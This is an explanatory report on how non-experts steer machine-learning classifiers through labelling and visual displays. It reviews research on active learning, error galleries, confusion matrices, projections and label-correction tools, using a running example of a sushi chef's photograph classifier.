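# How non-experts steer machine-learning models through visual feedback

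## Steering a model by correcting what it produces

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a spam filter, a specialist collects messages, labels each one as spam or legitimate, and runs an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs mostly match the labels. Preparing the data, choosing the algorithm and judging the result all take training that few people have. A nurse or a biologist may see at once that a model's output is wrong but have to explain the problem to a specialist and wait for a fix.

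Interactive machine learning offers a shorter route. A person looks at the model's output and corrects part of it, software recalculates the model, and the person looks again. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, describe repeated cycles of input and review that the user drives, and they assume a user with no deep understanding of machine learning. This report calls such a user a non-expert, and a non-expert who knows the subject matter, like the nurse, a domain expert. A correction is any action the user takes to change what the model does, and the update rule is the calculation that turns the action into a changed model, dataset or stored record. Fixing the item on the screen is relatively easy, but to be worthwhile, a correction should also improve the output on cases nobody has looked at yet.

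### A photograph classifier, round by round

A sushi chef might want software that finds photographs of "gourmet tuna" on the web. In *Agile Modeling*, Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) built a system for such tasks at Google Research. They recruited 14 volunteers, none of whom did machine-learning engineering, and each trained a classifier for a different concept. A classifier is a model that assigns items to categories, in the chef's case "gourmet tuna" and "everything else".

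The user starts by typing phrases that fit the concept ("tuna sushi") and phrases that come close but do not fit ("canned tuna"). The system then finds matching photographs using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, uses to represent an item. Similar items get similar numbers. The system's networks, CLIP and ALIGN, produce comparable embeddings for pictures and text, so the system can find the photographs whose embeddings are closest to that of each phrase. It shows the user 100 of these photographs, one at a time, and the user marks each yes or no. Each mark is a label, the answer the model should give for that item.

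The system then trains a small neural network that takes a photograph's embedding and returns the probability that the photograph shows the concept. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to bring those probabilities closer to the labels. A model's features are the properties it receives as input. Older image classifiers used features that people had designed, such as measurements of colour or texture. Here the features are the numbers in the embedding, and training does not change the large network that computes them.

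The new classifier then scores millions of unlabelled photographs, and the system gives the user the 100 with the smallest margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. A photograph at 0.52 for tuna and 0.48 against has a margin of 0.04. Labelling one at 0.97, with a margin of 0.94, would teach the classifier little. This is active learning, in which the algorithm chooses what the person labels, unlike visual-interactive labelling, where the person chooses from a display. After each round, the system adds the new labels to the old ones and trains the small network again on all of them. One initial batch and five further rounds, 600 labels in total, took 24 minutes on average.

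Other tools show the user more than a queue of doubtful cases. Many draw a projection, a two-dimensional map on which items placed close together are meant to be similar. A tin of tuna in the middle of a cluster of sashimi would be easy to spot. The map can also mislead, because two coordinates cannot preserve all the distances among items described by hundreds of numbers.

### Checking the result on new photographs

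A classifier could match all 600 labels and still do badly on a new photograph. A model overfits when it improves on the data it was trained on but stays the same or gets worse on new data. Stretcu and colleagues used an especially small network in the first round to guard against this, because a network with few weights has less capacity to memorise its training data.

The standard protection against overfitting is to divide the labelled data into three sets. The algorithm fits the model to the training set, the development set is used to check progress during the work, and the test set is withheld from both user and model until the final measurement. Endert, Ribarsky and colleagues (2018), in *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics*, explain that if a user tunes the model on the test set, performance on future data will generally fall, and the test set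 can no longer reveal the fall. Interactive tools encourage this mistake, because a user who keeps correcting the model until a score rises is tuning it on the data used to compute that score. Dudley and Kristensson warn that an interface which focuses users on accuracy alone is likely to promote overfitting, and that end users may be particularly ill suited to choosing test data that resembles the data the model will later be used on.

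In the photograph study, the researchers split the images themselves, using 100 million for training and another 100 million for testing. Each volunteer rated a sample of more than 500 test images. The baseline ranked photographs by how close their embeddings were to the embedding of the concept's name, which requires no labelling. On a measure of how well a ranking puts the right photographs ahead of the wrong ones, the classifier beat this baseline by at least 3% after five minutes of a user's time and by 16% after 24 minutes. With CLIP, the initial classifier, trained on the first 100 labels, did worse than the baseline. The gains began to flatten after three rounds of active learning.

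Real non-experts improved a model on photographs outside its training data, but the improvement was measured against each volunteer's own judgement. One volunteer decided that "stop sign" meant a real sign in traffic and rejected drawings and posters, so a classifier that accepted a poster scored lower. This test is right for a personal search tool but would be poor for a tumour detector, where the user can be wrong about the facts.

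### Rapid, focused and incremental updates

The usual way of working is much slower. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine-learning practitioners grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. At each meeting, the biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The practitioners would then adjust the settings, recompute the groups and call another meeting. The practitioners eventually became frustrated and wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

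Amershi and colleagues describe updates in interactive machine learning as rapid, focused and incremental. The model changes immediately after the user's input, only a particular aspect of it changes, and the change is small. They argue that these properties help non-experts, because a person who sees a small change follow directly from an action can tell what the action did and choose the next one accordingly, and a mistake does little harm. Trial and error then partly replaces the understanding of algorithms that a specialist would rely on. One experiment they describe fits this account. When researchers added undo and a history of earlier models to CueFlik, a tool for training image-search concepts, users performed more actions but ended up with better models in the same amount of time.

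These properties sometimes conflict. Users cannot see a small enough update, and Dudley and Kristensson cite work in which users had to put significant effort into labelling before they could notice any change. They also point out that a model may respond to input in ways its user finds unintuitive and unpredictable. Fast algorithms often give less accurate models. In the photograph system, with the number of labels held fixed, batches of 50 gave better classifiers than batches of 100 or 200, but each retraining left the user idle for a minute or two, so the researchers settled on 100. The updates were also not strictly focused, because retraining on all the labels can change the score of any photograph. "Rapid, focused and incremental" is therefore better read as a design goal than as a description of every system that goes by the name.

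Some students who trained gesture-controlled musical instruments changed their goals to suit what the software could do. This makes success harder to measure, since users may end up satisfied partly because they changed their goals.

### Where a user can act

People can also intervene at stages other than labelling. *What You See Is What You Can Change* (Sacha, Sedlmair and colleagues, 2017) sets out a framework that follows data through a machine-learning system and describes what a person could change at each stage through a visual display. The right-hand column applies the framework to the tuna photographs.

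| Stage | What the user can do | With the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Add labels, edit or remove items | Relabel a picture of canned tuna |
| Preparation | Change how much each feature counts, or what counts as similar | Give less weight to background colour |
| Model | Choose a model, or adjust its settings or structure | Accept more false alarms to miss fewer dishes |
| Display | Explore items, or move them so that the software makes one of the changes above | Drag two pictures together |
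| Evaluation | Compare results and decide what to do next | Check the ranking before and after a change |

Dragging a point on a display counts as a correction when the software translates the drag into new feature weights or a new constraint, an approach called semantic interaction. Much of what people do on a display, such as zooming in or recolouring the points, changes the view but not the model.

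Sacha and colleagues use two terms from the design theorist Donald Norman to describe how this can fail. A gulf of execution occurs when the user knows what should change but cannot find an action that changes it, and a gulf of evaluation occurs when the user cannot tell what an action did. A gulf of execution can occur even when the user only gives yes-or-no labels. The chef may reject a photograph because the fish looks old, but if the embedding captures mainly the plastic tray beneath it, the classifier learns from the tray instead of the fish.

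Dudley and Kristensson divide the work of building and using a model into selecting features, selecting a model, steering it, assessing its quality, deciding when to stop, and putting it to use. Most of the studies they reviewed examined only steering, with the researchers setting up the system and limiting the task beforehand. Good results in these studies don't show whether a non-expert could do the other steps unaided.

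### Two meanings of "black box"

A black-box model is one that people can use without seeing or understanding its inner workings. The volunteers with photographs and two possible answers used the model this way. Showing them its inner workings might not have helped. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) notes that changing a complex model's parameters directly is often ineffective or inefficient, particularly for people with little machine-learning experience.

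Whether a model is a black box to a correction tool depends on what the tool can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and analyse outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the network's internal activity and the ability to train it further. Access to training data, code and documentation is a separate category. A correction tool can need all of these kinds of access even if it hides everything from its user.

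What steering by correction requires depends on how the correction updates the model. *Opening the Black Box* (Mühlbacher, Piringer and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes controlling a computation while it runs, such as moving the centre of a group between two steps of a grouping algorithm, from running the algorithm again with different inputs. Only control during the run requires the algorithm to expose its intermediate state, but retraining a model by rerunning the algorithm still requires the training data and somewhere to run the training.

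Many organisations now have neither the weights nor the training data of the models they use. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys another firm's model typically holds the prompts, the logs and the store of documents that the system consults. It can still change the model's inputs or outputs, and *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) uses the same distinction to sort methods for image models available only as online services.

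On the input side, *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) describes BlackVIP, in which a small separate network adds a pattern to each image before it reaches the model. The software cannot calculate which way to adjust that network, so it estimates this from a few trial queries, each of which takes time and often costs money. On the output side, a second filter trained on the chef's corrections could remove canned tuna from the results of a commercial classifier. Both approaches are technically possible, but BlackVIP and similar methods optimise automatically, so their success is not evidence that a non-expert's corrections would work as well.

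### How far a correction reaches

The scope of an update is what stays changed afterwards. In the narrowest case, only the current output changes. The chef removes one picture from the results, and a near-identical one appears the next day.

A system can also store users' corrections and consult them later. In *Learning to Repair* (2021), a user comments on a language model's error, and the system saves the comment in a memory. When a similar case comes up, the system retrieves the comment, and a second model trained to make repairs uses it to correct the output. The original model doesn't change, so saved comments help with a new case only if the system retrieves the right one and applies it properly.

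The widest scope is the model itself, where one correction can alter any later output. That reach is also the danger. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that adapting a language model to fix errors in one area typically damages abilities elsewhere. It proposes leaving the base model frozen and training a small add-on:

$$s' = s + g\,B\,\phi(A h)$$

Here s holds the base model's scores for each possible next piece of text, s′ holds the corrected scores, and h is the model's final internal state. Matrix A compresses that state, a standard curve called GELU (φ) is applied to the result, and matrix B expands it into an adjustment for every score. The number g sets the strength of the adjustment and starts near zero, so at first the output barely changes. At the sizes given, the matrices contain about 34 million adjustable numbers. For the user, this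 still amounts to a change in the model, since every later output passes through the add-on. The add-on also requires access to h, which a service that returns only outputs does not provide.

The scope of a correction limits what an experiment can show. A correction that changes only the current output cannot improve performance on unseen cases, no matter how quickly the display updates.

### Who gives the corrections

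An end user will use the model's output, a domain expert knows the subject, and a crowd worker labels items for pay, usually online and with written instructions. One person can have more than one of these roles, as when a sushi chef who builds a private search tool is both domain expert and end user. But the person correcting a system is often not the one who will rely on it.

The photograph study compared two of these groups directly. On the seven harder concepts, classifiers trained on 600 labels from the volunteer whose concept it was beat classifiers trained on 3,000 labels from crowd workers, even though the workers had instructions written by the volunteers. Stretcu and colleagues found that the user's own labels helped more as concepts became more nuanced or difficult. A crowd may do just as well when everyone means the same thing by a word. The volunteers also labelled the test photographs,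 so the comparison measures how well each group conveyed a volunteer's meaning, not their knowledge of the subject.

Sacha and colleagues observe that domain experts may notice problems in how data came about that a data scientist would miss, yet overlook important properties of a model they treat as an off-the-shelf tool. They also caution that a model's output and an expert's expectations can agree and both misdescribe the data, though the expert will usually take the agreement as confirmation.

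Some experiments replace people with simulated users, which are programs that usually look up the correct answers. Stretcu and colleagues used one to extend their study to 100 more concepts and again saw gains over the unlabelled baseline. Fatigue and changes of mind don't affect a simulated user's labels, but Dudley and Kristensson report that a real user's concept can drift during labelling and that different users may label the same items quite differently. Endert and colleagues found that machine-learning research on user feedback generally simulated the feedback or collected it slowly offline, and seldom tested the methods inside a working visual tool.

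## Showing non-experts where a model fails

Users can correct only the errors they find, and the score that a tool shows first, overall accuracy, can hide a serious one. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 photographs. It gets 95% of the 900 daytime photographs right and 45% of the 100 night photographs:

$$\frac{900 \times 0.95 + 100 \times 0.45}{1000} = \frac{855 + 45}{1000} = 0.90$$

The model scores 90% overall, but night photographs, which make up a tenth of the collection, account for 55 of its 100 errors. On a new collection split evenly between day and night, the same model would score 70%.

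*ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three levels at which data scientists examine a classifier: one score for the whole dataset, scores for each class (each category the model can assign), and individual items. The overall score can hide the failure. The class scores can too, because "night" is not a class here. At the level of items, the failure is scattered over 55 separate mistakes, and someone has to see what they have in common.

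### Tables of confused classes

A confusion matrix is a table that counts items by their true class and the class the model assigned. For the sushi chef's classifier, one cell would count the tins of tuna the model accepted and another the gourmet dishes it rejected. The table shows which mistake is more common, but it leaves out anything that isn't a class, such as the lighting. A practitioner quoted in *Neo* (2021) said that thorough analysis "requires looking at lots of different distributions of the data".

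Readers of a confusion matrix also have to know which side of the table shows the actual outcomes and what a "false positive" is. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, studied these difficulties using software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Of 102 lay people surveyed, 98% had trouble with the terminology and 54% with the direction in which to read the data. In the main experiment, 483 people each answered 11 questions using one version of the display. Those with the standard table got 6.65 right on average. Replacing "positive" and "negative" with phrases such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended" raised the average to 8.18. A flow chart with the same wording raised it by another 0.73, although people did not rate it as easier to understand.

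Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019), in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, compared tables with bar charts and a technical graph called an ROC curve. Their 18 participants included six with no background in machine learning, mathematics or computer science. These six gave more wrong answers than the others, and the two who used tables were overconfident. With only two of the six seeing each display, the evidence is weak, but the result is worrying because someone who confidently misreads a table may correct the wrong thing.

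### Galleries and subgroups

A gallery displays the items the model misclassified, and the user looks for a pattern. This takes almost no technical knowledge, but the gallery leaves out everything the model got right. If most of the stop signs in a collection were photographed in snow, most of the errors will show snow too, even if snow doesn't make errors more likely.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw the wrong conclusion. They showed 15 participants groups of photographs in which a model had failed to detect an object. Two algorithms had assembled some of the groups by clustering similar errors, and other groups were random samples of errors. For each group, participants described in words the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did worse. The researchers then collected up to 40 new photographs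 that fitted each description and calculated a gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on all photographs of the object} - \text{accuracy on those that fit}$$

A description counted as correct if the gap exceeded a threshold (the paper gives 0.2 as an example). In the day-and-night collection, "taken at night" has a gap of 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, so it passes.

Across 180 descriptions, participants were right more often with the algorithms' groups than with random errors. However, descriptions that fitted more of the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct, and people often drew different conclusions from the same group. A gallery can therefore help people guess where a model fails, but it is a poor way to check those guesses. Johnson and colleagues warn that acting on a wrong guess can waste effort or even make the model worse on other groups.

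Results by subgroup provide the missing comparison by showing the 45% score at night beside the 95% score by day. But this works only if someone recorded when each photograph was taken and each subgroup contains enough photographs. With 100 night photographs, the margin of error on the 45% is about ten percentage points either way. With ten, a single answer changes the score by ten points. A user who checks dozens of subgroups that small will find some that look bad by chance.

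Some tools help users search for subgroups. In *Divisi* (2025), users edit the rules that define a subgroup and see on a map which items it covers. Six of nine participants used the map to discard subgroups that covered nearly the same items, and one noticed that many errors lay outside all the subgroups chosen so far. However, it was mainly participants already familiar with subgroup analysis who used these steps. *VibE* (2025) also lets users search by description, which helps when nobody has recorded the condition of interest. All the experts who tried it identified where and why a vision model failed, but they already used other tools for error analysis. Neither result shows that non-experts, such as nurses or chefs, could do the same.

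### Uncertainty marks

Many displays show the model's confidence beside each output or fade the outputs it is unsure about. This draws users' attention to uncertain outputs and away from confident mistakes. If a classifier gives wrong answers at night with 97% confidence, the display will steer users past them. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* that neural networks are sometimes overconfident.

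One alternative tested was a prediction set, which lists several possible labels instead of one. The software uses separate labelled images to set a cut-off so that the list contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The list is longer when the model's predictions are less certain, and it contained more than 100 labels for 1,179 of the 25,000 ordinary images held back for checking.

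In one experiment, 600 people recruited online each labelled 16 images with no help, with the model's top answer, with its top ten, or with a prediction set. Prediction sets helped on images the researchers degraded with effects such as blur and frost, but on ordinary images people with prediction sets were less accurate than people who saw the top answers with confidence scores. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports more favourable evidence from its own participants, so the benefit probably depends on the task.

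The 95% is also an average, so, like overall accuracy, it can hide poor results on some kinds of images. Sets that contain the right label for 98% of day photographs and only 68% of night photographs could still reach 95% over the whole collection. The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble those used to set the cut-off, and users can't tell from the display whether they do.

### How a projection misleads

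A patch of errors on a projection can reveal a failure that nobody thought to look for, but a projection can also hide one. Suppose three numbers describe each photograph, the last of them its brightness. Photograph A is at (0, 0, 0), B is at (1, 0, 10) and C is at (4, 0, 0). C is 4 away from A and B is about 10 away, so C is the closer match. A projection that drops brightness leaves C at 4 but puts B only 1 away, so B now looks like A's nearest neighbour. If the model fails on night photographs like A and succeeds on day photographs like B, the projection has mixed failures with successes. Real projections rarely just drop a number, but they can produce the same result.

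Maps that place similar items near each other can show groups that barely exist in the data. t-SNE, a popular method for drawing these maps, tries to keep each item's close neighbours near it. Earlier work had proved that it preserves clusters that are round and well separated. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any map with clear clusters could have come from strongly separated data or from data with almost no separation, so clear clusters on the map don't establish that the data has them. In one of its examples, t-SNE draws two distinct clusters from items that are all nearly the same distance apart.

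*All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that UMAP, a similar method, can give a slightly different map each time it runs, and that the distances between cell types on the map are meaningless. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret such distances anyway. Non-experts are unlikely to do better without help. A safer design would let the user click on a point and see its nearest neighbours in the original embedding.

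### What-if edits and interactive explanations

What-if editing lets a user change one input and see how the output changes. *The What-If Tool* (2019) gives an example from census data in which two models disagree about one person. When the user raises the person's capital gains, one model changes its answer and the two agree. The edit shows that this model responds to capital gains, but not which answer was right. With the photographs, a user could darken a daytime picture that the model gets right. If the model then gets it wrong, darkness itself is a more likely cause than something else night photographs share, such as restaurant tables. However, this tests just one picture, and a darkened picture only imitates a night photograph.

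In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) combined such edits with explanations. Some systems also let users correct the model by editing its explanations. The study had 24 participants, six for each combination of high or low experience in machine learning and in birdwatching. They saw mock-up explanations of a bird classifier in three forms. Heatmaps coloured the important parts of the image, concept explanations scored named features such as wings, and prototype explanations pointed to important regions learned from training images. Each form had a static version and three interactive ones: a slider that hid less important parts, labels that appeared under the cursor, and menus that changed the bird's features. Participants had about two minutes to explore each of the 12 displays, then named the bird parts that mattered most and least to the model.

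Participants preferred the pop-up labels to both the static displays and the editing menus, and found the labels made it easier to connect the explanation to the photograph. Twelve of the 24 participants found editing overwhelming. Six menus with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and a single edit could change both the prediction and the explanation. To cope, participants made one change at a time and undid it before the next in 61 of 72 trials. Still, 20 found editing useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six used it to clear up a misunderstanding of the static concept display.

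Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between versions. All participants had an academic or research affiliation, and none had to find an error or correct a model. The study is therefore better evidence of which controls people can manage than of whether those controls lead to good corrections. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users might keep editing until the explanation matches what they already believed.

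### Metrics and rules in Visus

People who know their subject well can still struggle to understand a tool that reports its results in statistical terms. *Visus* (Santos, Castelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that builds many models automatically and asks a domain expert to pick one. The researchers tested it with experts working on familiar data from their own fields, including a plant biologist and a manager at a US government agency, but they don't report how many people took part.

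Users liked the system overall but were unsure what its error measures meant or when to prefer one over another. The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model of daily road collisions is wrong by 4 every day, while another is exactly right for three days and wrong by 12 on the fourth. The second model has the lower mean absolute error, which is the average size of the mistakes (3 against 4). The first has the lower mean squared error, which squares each mistake before averaging (16 against 36). A transport official could say at once whether being wrong by 12 on one day is worse than being wrong by 4 on all four, if someone put the question in those terms.

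Users also struggled with a rule matrix, a grid of if-then rules taken from a simpler model that imitates the original. They said they understood it once an expert had explained it aloud, but the researchers report no test of their understanding.

A plain chart can show a failure that an error score doesn't. In a scenario Santos and colleagues use to illustrate the system, the model with the lowest error predicts the same number of collisions for every case. A scatter plot of predictions against true values makes this obvious, because the points form a horizontal line instead of a diagonal one.

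### How people wanted to steer

Crisan, Shang and Brochu (2023), in *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes*, asked what people would do when they saw a model's error. They recruited 20 people who regularly analysed data, and the first four took part in a pilot. Half had no formal training in machine learning but built machine-learning solutions at work, so they knew more than most non-experts. Participants saw genre labels for 50 films, supposedly produced by a model, in a table, a bar chart, a dot chart and a scatter chart resembling a projection. Some labels were deliberately wrong, such as *Dr. Strangelove* as a romance. Participants could move, recolour, resize or rewrite anything, and a researcher then changed the display by hand to imitate an updated model.

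The researchers recorded 43 different combinations of what participants changed and how they changed it. Participants with and without training made largely similar changes, and both groups found the scatter chart the hardest to reason about. One participant hesitated to move a point because doing so would change its distance to every other point. Trained participants also wanted to see performance measures, while the others wanted explanations of the model's behaviour.

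Participants corrected films they knew and left the rest alone. They wanted clear errors to count for more than debatable cases, such as whether *Die Hard* is a holiday film. Many of their changes would not fit an ordinary classifier, because participants gave a film several genres or adjusted the model's confidence directly. Two people, one from each group, declined to change anything. Three worried about putting their own bias into the model. No real model learned from these changes, so the study shows what people want to express but not whether it would improve predictions.

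### Choosing a display

Sometimes what looks like a model's error is a mistake in the label. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that treats misclassified items as probable labelling mistakes and helps users correct them. That assumption would be harmful with the night photographs if their labels were right, so a person has to look at the item itself before changing anything.

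| Suspected problem | Display to start with | Check before correcting |
|---|---|---|
| The model mixes up two classes | Confusion table in plain words | Which of the two mistakes matters more |
| It fails under a recorded condition | Accuracy by subgroup, with counts | Whether the subgroup is large enough |
| It fails under a condition nobody recorded | Gallery of errors | Accuracy on new items that fit the description |
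| Some items are unlike the training data | Projection with uncertainty marks | Nearest neighbours in the original embedding |
| The label is wrong | Gallery with labels and predictions | The item itself |
| The model relies on the wrong feature | Explanation plus one edit at a time | Whether the edit has the same effect on other items |

For the night photographs, a user might notice in a gallery that many of the errors are dark photographs, then sort a sample by time of day and find the 45%. The user could darken a few daytime pictures to test whether darkness is the cause. If it is, labelling more night photographs is a sensible correction to try, and relabelling the 55 mistakes one by one would achieve little, because their labels were already correct.

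## Correcting labels and image outlines

Labels are the simplest thing to correct. A user can change a wrong label, such as "gourmet dish" on a tin of tuna, or add one to an item that has none. In both cases, the software puts the new label into the training data and retrains the model.

### What retraining does with a label

Training looks for the network weights that make a total as small as possible:

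$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} c_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x is an item, y is its label, and f(x) is the model's output when its weights are θ. The loss ℓ measures how far the output is from the label, and c is how much the item counts, normally 1. Changing a label changes one y in this sum, and labelling a new item adds a term.

With the standard loss for yes-or-no labels, each item pushes the model's raw score for it up or down in proportion to c(y − p), where p is the probability the model gives to "yes" and y is the label, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the chef labels two dishes as gourmet tuna, and the model had given them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they push with strengths of 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Correcting a confident mistake can therefore change a model more than confirming a right answer, but a mistaken correction pushes just as hard in the wrong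 direction. Each label is also only one term among hundreds or thousands in the loss, so the model may still get the corrected item wrong after retraining.

Software can make a correction count for more by raising c. If a tenth of the training photographs show night scenes, setting c to 9 for each of them gives them the same total weight as the daytime ones. But the model still has the same few night scenes to learn from, and it may overfit to them. Labelling more night photographs takes more effort but adds new scenes to the training data.

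A label can also spread to other items without retraining. Arendt, Saldanha and colleagues designed a tool called CHISSL that does this (*Towards Rapid Interactive Machine Learning*, 2019). Before the user starts, the software builds a tree by merging the most similar items into groups, then merging the groups until only one is left. When the user labels an item, every unlabelled item takes the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, measured along the branches of the tree. This took under two milliseconds in a web browser for a collection of 45,000 items.

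The speed depends on fixing the tree in advance, so corrections cannot change the tree. If it groups photographs by lighting and the chef cares about fish, a label will spread to the wrong photographs. Arendt and colleagues saw a version of this problem when poor clustering produced one giant group, and dragging items out of it had little effect on the rest. The tree also covers only items in the original collection. To handle new ones, the designers trained an ordinary classifier on the spread labels. They tested this by having a program supply correct labels and holding back a fifth of each dataset. CHISSL's labels produced better classifiers for human activity data than labels spread by a much slower standard method, but worse ones for newsgroup posts.

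### Who should choose the items

In the photograph study by Stretcu and colleagues, the algorithm chose most of the items, picking those with the smallest margin. A photograph at 0.5 will push with a strength of 0.5 whichever answer the user gives, so it is a reasonable one to ask about. But a small margin can have two causes, and labelling helps much more with one than with the other. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, explains the difference with a measure called BALD. It compares the predictions of several candidate models that are all plausible given the labels so far:

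$$\text{BALD}(x) = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each model's prediction})$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 for an even split between two answers and 0 for a certain answer. Two photographs can have the same average prediction of 0.5 but different BALD scores. If every model gives 0.5 for the first, perhaps because the dish is a borderline case, BALD is 1 − 1 = 0, and a label would do little to show which model is right. If half the models are certain that the second shows gourmet tuna and half are certain that it doesn't, BALD is 1 − 0 = 1, and a label would rule out half the models. A queue ordered by margin ranks the two photographs equally, so a user may spend a lot of time on cases that nobody could settle.

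Like uncertainty marks, a queue of uncertain items misses cases where the model is confident but wrong. Holm's *VILOD* (2025) adds that such queues can contain redundant items and outliers while neglecting parts of the dataset. *Scalable Class-Centric Visual Interactive Labeling* (2025) notes that answering the system's questions one after another can also become monotonous and frustrating.

In visual-interactive labelling, the person chooses which items to label, usually from a projection of the data. Bernard, Hutter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing visual-interactive labeling with active learning*, compared the two approaches in a three-part experiment. They found that visual-interactive labelling can outperform active learning if the projection separates the classes well. Visual cues about the model's state improved the results of visual-interactive labelling.

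Later papers summarise this experiment differently. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) reports that active learning was more effective, while visual-interactive labelling was more efficient and did particularly well on simple tasks and at the start of labelling. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people's choices can match or beat active learning, especially early on. Both summaries are compatible with a result that depends on the task, and neither supports a general claim that people choose better than algorithms.

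The condition is hard for a user to check in advance because every point on the map is the same colour until labelling starts. Even clusters that t-SNE hasn't exaggerated may reflect something other than the classes.

In *Interactive visual labelling versus active learning* (2020), Chegini, Bernard and colleagues separated choosing which items to label from labelling them. Nine people who knew machine learning each chose 30 items, one at a time, and the software supplied the correct label for each. They did this for 200 images of handwritten digits and for statistics on 192 countries in four income groups. They used three displays: a t-SNE map, a grid of scatter plots, and a chart that draws each item as a line across several parallel axes.

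With all three displays, classifiers were more accurate when people chose the items to label than when active learning did, and the map gave the most accurate ones. Active learning caught up on the digits as labels accumulated, but on the countries people were ahead from about the tenth label onwards. Active learning often did worse than random selection, at least within the first 30 labels. A model trained on a handful of items has little basis for judging what it is unsure about.

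People using the map started by looking for distinct clusters and choosing items near the centres, then moved on to outliers and items that seemed to be in the wrong group. In *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithms*, Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues (2018) turned strategies like these into algorithms. They similarly found that choosing by clusters and dense areas worked well early, and that choosing by how well the classes separate worked better later.

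The conditions in the nine-person study favored human choice because the collections were small and nobody could attach a wrong label. Chegini and colleagues also do not describe a separate test set, so the study is better evidence of which items are useful to label than of how a finished model would perform on other data.

### Three tools tested in use

Participants in the CHISSL study had to supply the labels themselves. The 25 students, ten of them from the social sciences, had five minutes for each task. In one interface, each class had a row showing an item already labelled, a borderline item and up to five typical ones, and participants dragged misplaced items to the correct row. The other interface used the same algorithm but showed one item at a time, always the one farthest from those already labelled.

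The better interface depended on the material. Letting people choose led to slightly better predictions for the rest of the collection when the items were photographs of easily confused things, such as ice cream and mashed potato, but to worse predictions when they were newsgroup posts. Arendt and colleagues suggest that this is because people can search pictures at a glance, while text offers fewer visual cues.

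The third dataset described housing areas, and participants used a chart of each area's features to assign it to one of six price levels. Their labels were more accurate with choice, scoring an average of 0.41 out of 1, against 0.32 with the queue. The model's predictions improved on a measure that counts every item equally but got worse on one that counts every price level equally. Most items were in the middle price levels, so the model probably got better at common cases and worse at rare ones. A user who cared about the cheapest homes might have been better off with the queue.

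In a study of 25 students, Arendt and colleagues found little evidence that familiarity with machine learning affected performance. This is encouraging for non-experts, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference. Some participants found the display changed too fast to follow. The designers responded by marking which items had joined or left each group after a correction, so users could see its effect.

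A map becomes harder to use when it contains thousands of points or the classes overlap. *cVIL* (Matt, Zeppelzauer and Waldner, 2024) replaces the map with one curve for each class, showing how many of the items the model assigned to that class were certain or doubtful. The user selects a stretch of the curve, looks at some of the images in it, and labels them individually or all at once.

Sixteen people with computer-science backgrounds used these curves and a t-SNE map to label sets of 2,000 portraits by hair colour or by whether the person wore glasses. They stopped when they believed every label was right. Among the 15 participants whose results were analysed, median accuracy was 98.4% with the curves and 96.05% with the map, or about 32 wrong portraits instead of 79. The difference in time, 16 minutes against 18 and a half, was not statistically significant. The accuracy scores include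 both the participants' labels and the model's predictions for the rest of the set, so they measure how accurately the whole set was labelled rather than how well the model would label new portraits.

The researchers excluded the sixteenth participant, who had picked the wrong class for a batch and sharply reduced the model's accuracy, from their comparison of the displays. They argue that this mistake could have happened with either display, which is a fair reason for the exclusion. But for anyone deciding whether to use batch labels, it is one of the most useful results in the study, because it shows that one slip can put hundreds of wrong labels into the training data. The researchers propose a warning when the chosen class doesn't match the curve from which the user selected the images.

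A lower c also limits the damage. In simulations of the tool, Matt and colleagues gave each batch label a c of 0.1. For every class, they used ten times as many batch labels as the class with the fewest individual labels had. Each class's batch labels therefore counted as much in total as the individual labels in that class with the fewest. Batch labelling beat active learning on the most complex dataset in these simulations, but the simulated user always stopped a batch just before the first error. With real users, batch labels did not notably improve accuracy.

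VILOD combines human choice with the algorithm's suggestions for object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and names it. The user sees a t-SNE map, a heat map of the model's uncertainty and the images that active learning would pick, then decides which to label. Holm tried three strategies for five rounds each: exploring the structure of the data, focusing on uncertainty, and balancing all the cues. The results were competitive with automatic selection by uncertainty, and the balanced strategy produced the best final model. These cases show what a strategy can achieve, but they do not test whether non-experts such as nurses or biologists would think of it.

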